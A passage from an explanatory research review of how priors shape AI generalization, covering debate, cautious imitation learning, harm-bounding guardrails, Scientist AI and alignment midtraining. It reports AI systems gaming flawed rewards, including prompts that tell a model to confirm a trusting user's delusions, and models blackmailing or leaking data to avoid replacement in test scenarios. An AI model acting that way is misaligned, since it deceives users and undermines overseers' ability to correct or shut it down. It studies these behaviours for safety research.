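In *Learning the smooth prior*, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, showed why the relations between the statements in Z are hard to separate. He imagined that a model produces the statements and can move gradually from one to another. It might start with "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", change a word or two at a time, and arrive at "Tomatoes are usually red". Neighbouring statements mean almost the same thing, and the first and last are unrelated, but the dependence doesn't stop at any point in between. So nobody can sort the statements into independent groups, judge each group and multiply the results. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that a model in an earlier experiment of this kind produced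 "i can't do it" and "i can do it" one after the other. A Z that contained both would have a probability of zero, unless the model attached a degree of confidence to each statement.

People usually cope with complicated sets of claims by arguing from a few at a time. Irving hoped that the probability of the whole text Z might similarly be calculated from the probabilities of small groups of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true. For the events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4", each pair occurs together with probability 1/4, when the die shows 1, and so do all three. If the third event is instead "2 or 3", each pair still occurs together with probability 1/4, but all three never do. A dishonest debater could therefore report the probability of every pair truthfully and still mislead the judge about the whole.

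Shah thought that ordinary debate might be enough. If one model gives Z a probability of 10^−30 and another gives it 10^−24, they can split the text, find the part where their probabilities differ, and repeat until they reach a single sentence. They must then settle how probable that sentence is given the rest of Z, which no person can take in at once. Shah expected further debate to resolve this, with both sides able to quote Z. Irving had tried and failed to work out what such a debate would look like, and he took this as evidence that a suitable method may not exist, or may at least take work to find.

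They also disagreed about more capable models. Shah expected that some deceptive argument would eventually exploit any assumption that was only approximately true, so the groups of statements might have to get larger as models improved. Irving answered that an approximation can withstand any adversary if its errors are bounded. In a numerically stable computation, for example, even an extremely intelligent adversary cannot find inputs that push the rounding errors past the guaranteed bound. But to set such a bound for Z, researchers would first have to understand how the assumption fails.

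A solution would also be valuable outside this scheme. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that stimulus spending makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, while raising the minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. An AI could recommend both policies in separate conversations, and a debate about either one might never expose the contradiction. A method for rating Z as a whole would have to check for inconsistencies like this.

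### Experiments with hypotheses in plain language

Language models have made searching over texts practical, though on a much smaller scale than Christiano imagined. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, describes an older approach called latent language, which uses a neural network to propose texts and picks the one with the lowest loss on the training examples. In Christiano's terms, it scores each text by its fit to the data and leaves out the prior.

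Ellis added a prior and tested the method on the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers from a hidden set and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to it. A language model proposed descriptions such as "powers of two" and translated each into a program that picks out its members from 1 to 100. The method assumes that the examples are mostly random draws from the set, so the smallest set that contains them all fits best. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 are about (50/7)^4, or 2,600, times as likely under "powers of two", which has 7 members, as under "even numbers", which has 50.

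Ellis first used an existing language model's probability for each description as the prior, which matched people's ratings reasonably well. Fitting the prior to human ratings made the match very close, even on ratings left out of the fitting, with only 50 to 100 proposed descriptions. It also improved average accuracy at learning concepts. A similar prior over Python programs did worse, as did an earlier program-learning system that considered 10,000 hypotheses. The number ratings were averages over eight people, who rated numbers and did not judge how plausible the descriptions were. The experiment supports the idea that a useful prior can come from human judgement, but it leaves out the step that looks hardest for a large Z.

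Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, paired each English description with a program and used a prior that favours short descriptions. As each example arrives, a language model revises a small set of hypotheses, and the system reweights them by how well their programs match the evidence. They tested the system on 250 tasks in which people infer a procedure from example inputs and outputs. With a budget of five proposals, it predicted people's performance on each task far better than an earlier system that searched up to 500,000 programs.

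That study set out to reproduce human reasoning, including its faults. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on the rule "numbers around 30", and they stick to it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on "multiples of three" and ignore the 31. The system of Piriyakulkij and colleagues showed the same effects, and in another game, extra computation eventually made it less like people. Learning from people can therefore mean learning their mistakes. Christiano's score avoids this sensitivity to order because a sum over the examples is the same in any order. However, people's judgements of how plausible a text is could contain other mistakes.

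*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), an AI safety experiment, comes closer to Christiano's purpose. It searches over system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before each task. One model, the executor, carries out the tasks. A stronger model reads the executor's answers and the rewards they earned, then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt earns more reward on the same tasks, it joins a pool from which the search continues. The prompt corresponds to Z and the executor to f, except that the executor isn't trained to answer as a person would.

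The rewards were deliberately flawed. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the executor was rewarded for following it. In another, the reward favoured agreement with delusional ideas, but only for users who had shown that they trusted AI uncritically. In the third, the executor had to criticize its own word puzzles, although admitting flaws could lower its grade. Prompts that led to frequent cheating usually described openly how to cheat. One example, printed in the earlier post *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, lists the signs of a sceptical user and a trusting one, with instructions to debunk the sceptical user's suspicions and confirm the trusting user's. Models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning mentioned the cheating less consistently in their written reasoning.

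The search had no term for plausibility, so human standards mainly entered afterwards. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the passages about cheating, as a person could have done. Cheating fell, and performance by the intended standard rose. Deletion is stronger than a low prior because extra reward can't bring a deleted passage back, but someone has to recognize what to delete. The models that rewrote the prompts also seemed to avoid suggesting cheating until the researchers asked for it. Their earlier training acted as a kind of prior over the texts they proposed.

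In two of the three settings, the readable prompts all earned less reward than reinforcement learning did, although reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many runs of the executor. Showing the rewriting model some answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap in some cases. The tasks were simple, and Biddulph and Carroll expect that the best balance between performance and readability will need knowledge in weights as well as in prompts.

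Some of the behaviour also came from the executor and never appeared in the prompts. In an early version of the word puzzles, the executor rarely criticized itself whatever the prompt, so the prompts did not need to mention it. Remnants of a trick could also survive editing. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* gives the example of a prompt that advised using jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the executor support users' delusions with pseudoscience. A reader would see odd style advice and might not guess its effect. Christiano's scheme needs an f that responds to a text as people would, but the executor did not respond that way.

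## Can a learner keep several hypotheses and act only where they agree?

A learner that keeps several models at once does not need the intended one to be the most probable. Suppose a malign model and the intended model both fit all the data, and the prior favours the malign one by 1,000 to 1. A learner that follows the most probable model will follow the malign one. But if the learner acts only when both models would do the same thing, and otherwise stops or asks someone, the malign model can make it stop but can't make it do anything the intended model would not do. The prior only has to give the intended model enough weight to stay among the models the learner compares.

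### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm with proofs, which reached alignment researchers as a "formal solution to the inner alignment problem". The learner (the imitator) has to act as a particular person (the demonstrator) would, in a world that never restarts. It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator chooses an action. At each step:

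1. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose in advance.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives to the demonstrator choosing it. It takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

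If one kept model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If a malign model gives a harmful action a probability of 1 and the true model gives it 0, every action has a probability of 0 under at least one of the two models, so the imitator always asks.

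This protection lasts as long as the true model of the demonstrator stays on the kept list. When the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by p/m, where p is the probability that the true model gave the action and m is the weighted average over all models. One divided by the weight therefore changes by a factor of m/p. Since actions really do occur with probability p, the expected value of that factor is the sum of p × m/p, which is at most 1. A quantity that does not grow on average has at most a one in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. If the true model starts with weight w, its weight therefore has at most a chance of α/w of ever falling below α, and above α it is sure to stay on the list. So

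P(the true model is always kept) ≥ 1 − α/w

A second theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If it asks with probability θ at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most N × α^−3 × (24/w + 12), where N is the number of possible actions. The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. A third theorem covers disasters, including ones nobody anticipated. As long as the true model stays on the list, the theorem limits the probability, with the imitator in charge, of any event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. That limit falls slowly, roughly with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity.

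Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the agent says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives 3^12, or 531,441, possible models. With α at 10^−14, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs. That is about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps in which clients wanted a recommendation, and no client ever quit. At step 1,000 of one run, the true model gave a certain recommendation a probability of 0.222, while the kept models ranged from 0.111 to 0.444, so the imitator used the lowest value, 0.111.

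The theorems guarantee much less than this performance. If the models start with equal weight, the true one stays on the list with probability at least 0.999999994. But the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10^50, even though the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The proof shows that asking eventually tapers off, but gives no useful estimate of when. Cohen and colleagues call the bound's dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether it can be improved.

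They also assume *realizability*, meaning that the true model is on the original list, and they require α to be a few orders of magnitude below that model's prior weight, which nobody knows. The theorem about disasters also assumes that the world reacts the same way regardless of who chose the action. The guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, a person who must be available to answer. It covers a safe copy of that person and offers no way to exceed that person's abilities.

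### What if the search never finds the intended model?

Hubinger doubted that the result helps with neural networks. The algorithm needs a ranked list of probable models, whereas gradient descent returns one network. If gradient descent acts like a search for the single most probable model under a simplicity prior, it is hard to see how to get the next most probable models from it. When a deceptive model is easier to find than the intended one, training will return only the deceptive model, and the intended model won't be available to block an action by disagreeing.

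Another researcher, defending the approach, suggested training repeatedly from different random starts to get something like the top few models. Hubinger expected these networks to behave too much alike, especially as they get larger. The evidence on this is mixed. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with different random seeds behave differently on stress tests, but in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, networks of several designs all relied on the same simplest feature. A learner that asks for help only when its networks disagree would act on that shortcut without asking.

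The second suggestion was to train one network to abstain. The designers would generate many artificial worlds from a simplicity prior and reward the network for predicting only when it has good grounds for confidence. If the real world resembles another draw from the same prior, nothing would distinguish training from use, so a malign model would have no signal for when to misbehave. Hubinger replied that a useful system would also need real text, which would reveal the date, or whether anyone had factored a famous large number, an event that trainers can't stage. He eventually agreed that the difficulty was the realizability assumption (here, that the real world looks like a draw from the training prior), and he doubted that it would hold in practice.

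Cohen and colleagues concede something similar, since a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. They think a close enough model would plausibly be good enough, but they have not proved it. Hubinger's objection seems right as far as it goes. The theorems describe what a learner can safely do with a list that contains a good model, but someone still has to produce that list.

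### Training models to disagree

One way to get a more varied list is to train for variety directly. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) did this with a network that has several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answers. The method uses labelled examples from the old situation and unlabelled ones from the new. Training lowers

loss = error on the labelled examples + λ₁ × (mutual information between the heads on the unlabelled examples) + λ₂ × (a regularizing term)

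where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the extra terms count. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's, so the second term pushes the heads towards different features. A head could also satisfy that term by giving the same answer to everything. The last term discourages this by keeping each head's mix of answers close to the mix of labels in the old data. In a second stage, the method finds the new examples on which the heads disagree most, asks for their labels, and returns the head that gets the most right.

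For the stars and moons, the designer would add unlabelled pictures in which shape and corner are unrelated. If one head learned the shape rule and another the corner rule, they would disagree on about half of these pictures, and labelling one of those would show which head to keep. The disagreement identifies the pictures worth labelling, so the designer doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance. But someone must first collect pictures that break the usual pairing of shape and corner, and a small number of heads may not include one that learned the intended rule.

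Labels still can't expose a malign model that behaves as intended on every example collected so far. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues can handle this case because it keeps comparing its models for as long as it acts. Ensembles can do the same with less computation. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 imitator that was more robust in experiments because it handed control back to the demonstrator when the models in its ensemble disagreed too much.

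### Bounding the chance of harm

Asking a demonstrator at every disagreement is wasteful if most disagreements are harmless. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same kind of list to a narrower question, which is how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Their models are theories of the world, and a *guardrail*, a check that can block an agent's actions, consults them before each one. With the same rule for keeping theories,

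P(harm | the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | τ) among the kept theories τ

This holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is again the prior weight of the true theory. The proof is that, with this probability, the true theory is always on the list, so its estimate of harm can't exceed the highest estimate on the list.

Take three theories that began with equal prior weight, and an action that the guardrail should block if the chance of harm is above 1%:

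| Theory | Weight after the data | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 2% | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 50% | 0.0050 |

Averaging the theories by weight gives a 0.77% chance of harm, so a guardrail that averages allows the action. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps A and B but drops C, whose weight of 0.01 is below 0.05 × 1. The bound is then 2%, and the guardrail blocks the action. Its bounds hold with only 85% confidence, however, because α/w is 0.05 divided by 1/3, or 0.15. With α = 0.005, the rule keeps C, the bound rises to 50%, and the confidence rises to 98.5%. If A is true, the guardrail has blocked a nearly harmless action because of a theory with a weight of 1%, but averaging would have allowed an action with a 50% chance of harm if C is true.

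Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no list. It divides the largest figure in the last column by w times the permitted chance of failure. At 98.5% confidence, that is 0.005 / (1/3 × 0.015), or 100%, which is uninformative. If the examples are independent and come from one fixed source, the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It takes the theory with the largest figure in the last column, here C, and uses its estimate of 50%. After enough examples, the estimate chosen this way will be at least as high as the true chance of harm, but the theorem does not give the number of examples needed.

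They tested the guardrails on an agent that chooses repeatedly among ten options with uncertain rewards. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, one of 1,024 possibilities. A reward above a certain size causes an explosion that ends the episode, so profit conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely set off an explosion but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail blocked little, and the agent often set off an explosion. At values in between, it performed about as well as plain averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. So in this test, the guarantee brought no clear practical gain at the settings where the agent could still act usefully.

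Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% chance of harm per action. An agent that took that risk 25 times would have a 93% chance of dying. The limit on each action therefore has to be far lower than the total risk people would accept.

The list has one advantage over a single best theory. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. This is close to the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator in the diamond vault. The theories make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, both probably stay on the list. If the theory that predicts actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, it can lead the guardrail to block the first attempt to tamper.

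Nobody can list the theories and compute their weights for a language model or anything else that large. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights, or sampling theories in proportion to their weight. They add that finding which theories to keep is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Using a learned estimate also brings back the old problem that the agent proposing actions might learn to find the estimator's mistakes.

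### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building AI around a system called Scientist AI, which predicts and explains but has no goals. One use would be as a guardrail for AI agents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account so far.

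The central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Two requirements are meant to keep it from acquiring aims. The training data must distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training must also never score the Predictor by the effects of its answers on the world. A separate program then uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the program withholds the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor returns 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the program withholds it.

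This design abstains when predicted harm is high, without requiring a set of theories to agree. The Predictor approximates the weighted average over theories, so in the case of A, B and C it would estimate the risk at 0.77%, not 50%. The protection against a malign Predictor has to come from elsewhere, and the 2026 paper offers this bound:

P(training returns a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by their loss. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the proof only adds up the groups, so the strength of the bound depends on how small C and R are.

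They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 messages for each. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. A single hidden aim could cause all 10,000 errors. As in the dispute over counting arguments, the share of parameter settings that contain such an aim may be very different from the share of error patterns that look as if one caused them.

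The argument for C being small is that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it does not directly favor dangerous Predictors. That would remove one important source of unwanted aims. But the inner agents that worried Christiano don't need such a reward, because they gain influence by predicting well. Bengio and colleagues answer that an inner agent would either reveal its planning in the explanations the system writes out or have to keep up a pattern of errors that raises the loss. They grant that it could hold beliefs that are never put into words. LawZero writes that this training "does not produce a schemer", which is more than the paper proves.

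The paper proposes testing R by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none would not confirm it. Few if any random networks will have a loss as low as a trained network's, so ordinary sampling would miss the most important cases. Methods from statistical physics, such as the random walk that Pakman and colleagues used to count networks, might find them.

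No one has yet tested any of this on a working system. The experimental study on LawZero's research page found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. One of the disturbances is also a common training technique, so a model might use it to recognize training, which a malign solution needs to do. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

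After successful training, the Predictor should give the same probability whether it answers a question directly or considers possible explanations and averages over them. This consistency can already be measured in ordinary models. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current language models for it. Each model read some records, such as a fault inspection log, and then, in separate conversations, estimated the probability of an event, of each hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the probability implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency.

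In all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large where the gap was above 0.5 on the log-odds scale as where it was below 0.1. A large gap could therefore be a reason to abstain, and measuring it requires neither a second model nor a known answer. A small gap is a much weaker reason to trust an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was only 0.08, but its answers were off by 0.34. An inner agent that deliberately kept its answers consistent would also show no gap.

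## Does what a language model learns before fine-tuning decide how fine-tuning generalizes?

Nobody can write down a prior over everything a large model might learn and then compute with that prior, but a designer can generate artificial problems from a chosen prior and train a network on them until its predictions match those the prior implies. If something similar worked for behaviour, developers could influence how a language model generalizes by choosing the text they train it on before fine-tuning (further training on examples of the behaviour they want).

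### Training on samples from a prior

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced *prior-fitted networks*. The designer specifies a prior as a procedure that generates tasks. Each training step draws a new task and trains the network to predict the label of one example from some other labelled examples. After training, the network takes a real dataset as input and predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without updating its weights.

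The stars and moons show why this works. Suppose 90% of the artificial tasks label pictures by shape and 10% by corner, and the examples in each task fit both rules. The network then has to label a picture on which the rules disagree. Training penalizes it by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. If it always gives the shape answer a probability of 0.9, its average penalty is 0.33. The average is 0.47 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.69 at 0.5, and no value does better than 0.9. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because examples that fit both rules leave the prior odds at 9 to 1. In general, training pushes the network towards

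P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, τ) × P(τ | D)

where D is the set of labelled examples, x is the new input, y is its label, and the sum runs over every task τ that the procedure can generate. The designer sets the prior odds by choosing the mix of tasks. As *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, this mix also strongly affects how uncertain the network's predictions are.

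The best-known prior-fitted network is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables such as loan records. Most of its artificial tables come from structural causal models, which are random webs of variables in which each depends on a few others. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that training used about 130 million artificial tables. The latest version, described in *TabPFN-3* (2026), also trained only on artificial data. It handles tables with a million rows, and its strongest variant beat every rival outside the TabPFN family on a standard benchmark.

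Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, applied the method to text. Their prior generates artificial languages, each from a random web of a few dozen variables that produces one byte at a time. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of this output and no real language, then gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages with its weights fixed. Its prediction loss fell from 8 bits per byte, the rate for pure guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits after a million bytes. The model stayed at chance on the binary digits of π, which Solomonoff's prior would eventually predict because a short program can print them. Real text influenced the prior somewhat, because the researchers chose its settings by how well training carried over to real languages.

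A prior-fitted network also reproduces the faults of its prior. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the artificial training data and real lending data can make predictions less accurate and the stated probabilities less reliable. It is hard to tell which parts of a prior matter. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) notes that the second version of TabPFN changed both the prior and the architecture, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the prior.

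In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) came closer to what happens in fine-tuning. They sampled artificial languages from a Bayesian model and adjusted a network's starting weights until it could learn each language from a few examples through ordinary training. When they trained this network on English, it handled recursion (phrases nested inside phrases) and priming (the tendency to reuse a recent sentence structure) better than a standard network did. A reply, *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026), disputes that this procedure gives the network a prior. Early training might instead give it useful mechanisms, such as a way of counting, that make some patterns easier to learn. The same doubt applies to language models, whose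 early training could pass on abilities, preferences or both.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

A language model's pretraining text contains a great deal about AI, from the plots of films in which machines turn on people to research on deceptive models. Developers do not sample this text from a prior over conduct, but a model that has to continue a conversation as an AI assistant may draw on it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour the *alignment prior* and tests whether training on different documents changes it.

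They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from the web, then on 50 billion in *midtraining*, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that uses higher-quality text. One version was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news stories and film plots, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

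The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible actions. One question asks the model to design its own successor, which it can make loyal either to its developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the artificial documents described similar situations, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates before any fine-tuning:

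| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is less informative because the documents had covered those situations thousands of times. The fall from 40% to 6% shows that the effect extended to situations without matching documents, although the questions had the same form and the same language model had written them. Filtering helped less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues note that in the good documents an AI often considers a harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered training data contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

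All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model that had read about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. This doesn't fit a simple Bayesian picture in which fine-tuning multiplies each model's prior odds by the same factor, because that would have kept the models in the same order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

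Developers could train an existing model on such documents. Adding them only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning took about a tenth as many documents as adding them throughout, and the fine-tuned model made misaligned choices only two percentage points more often. The extra documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 points.

This evidence is limited because the models are small, each version was trained only once, and choosing between two written options reveals less about a model than its actions would. The good documents also did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.

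### Documents that explain the examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can determine which of two interpretations a model learns from the same fine-tuning examples. The examples expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a general taste for affordable things, a general taste for American things, or no wider taste at all.

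The experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. One was first trained on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to attachment to America. Both were then fine-tuned on the same cheese data. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents tended to choose cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

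As with the stars and moons, something the model learned earlier determined which of two rules it adopted when both fit the fine-tuning data. Here the documents stated the intended reason explicitly, so they can only help with ambiguities that the designers have noticed. They resemble the background text in Christiano's scheme, except that nothing in the training forces the model to rely on them.

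Li and colleagues then applied the method to *agentic misalignment*, in which a model that can take actions does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In their test, a model handling a company's email discovers that it may soon be replaced and has a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking company data. The documents explained a set of principles, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations in which an assistant followed these principles.

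Training on both the documents and the conversations cut the rate of misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, two open models from Alibaba. The baseline, which used conversations with written-out reasoning but no documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Training on the documents alone was also much less effective than training on both.

The advantage can disappear as fine-tuning data accumulate. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, fine-tuning took 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach about the same results, depending on the model and on whether the conversations included reasoning. But on Qwen3-32B, with enough conversations that included reasoning, the results were about the same with or without the documents, and both rates approached zero. A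 prior should lose influence this way when the data can distinguish between the hypotheses. Alternatively, a difference may have remained, but the test had become too easy to reveal it.

The content of the documents mattered too. Li and colleagues compared a list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions improved behaviour. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies as a justification for harm in 20% of cases. Adding subrules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations reduced it to 2%.

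### Why did OpenAI find so little effect?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported largely negative results from a test on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens). They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then learned to solve mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, mostly through reinforcement learning, and received no safety training.

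On the two-option questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. Seven further tests used conversations. On five of these, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones scored alike, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, training on the bad documents led to better behaviour than training on the good ones. In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Averaged over these tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

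The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Tice and colleagues measured alignment mainly with two-option questions, and OpenAI also found an effect on those questions. OpenAI's new finding was that the effect did not extend to behavior less closely related to the documents.

The result is harder to reconcile with the large effect on agents that Li and colleagues found. The amount of training text probably doesn't explain the difference, because they used about an eighth as many tokens as OpenAI did. But their documents explained principles, while OpenAI's described fictional AI systems making particular choices. Li and colleagues also followed the documents with examples of good conduct. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the documents had no such examples to help its model interpret.

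OpenAI's reinforcement learning may also have outweighed any effect of the documents. It rewarded correct solutions, and all three copies became better behaved on most of the conversation tests as this training continued. Korbak and colleagues suggest other possibilities, including that the documents came too late in training or were too few. Both kinds of document may also have helped in conversation by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of what the AI in them did. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

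### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Experiments at Anthropic suggest that the effect of training on documents can survive reinforcement learning if the rewards encourage the same behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When a model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI characters behave in dramatic stories. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

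The team tried changing those expectations with stories about AI systems that behave admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories did not target blackmail, and many just described a difficult conversation. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the improvement would last by training four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Three of the versions had already been trained on the constitution documents, and they kept their advantage. In OpenAI's test, by contrast, the rewards were unrelated to the conduct that the documents described. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

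They also compared ways of choosing the fine-tuning examples. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios much like the test reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. A much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice worked equally well, although these looked quite different from the test.

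Training on the advice conversations also improved results on a broader automated audit, whereas training on imitations of the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included imitations of the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the imitations, so its good behaviour was partly specific to situations like the test.

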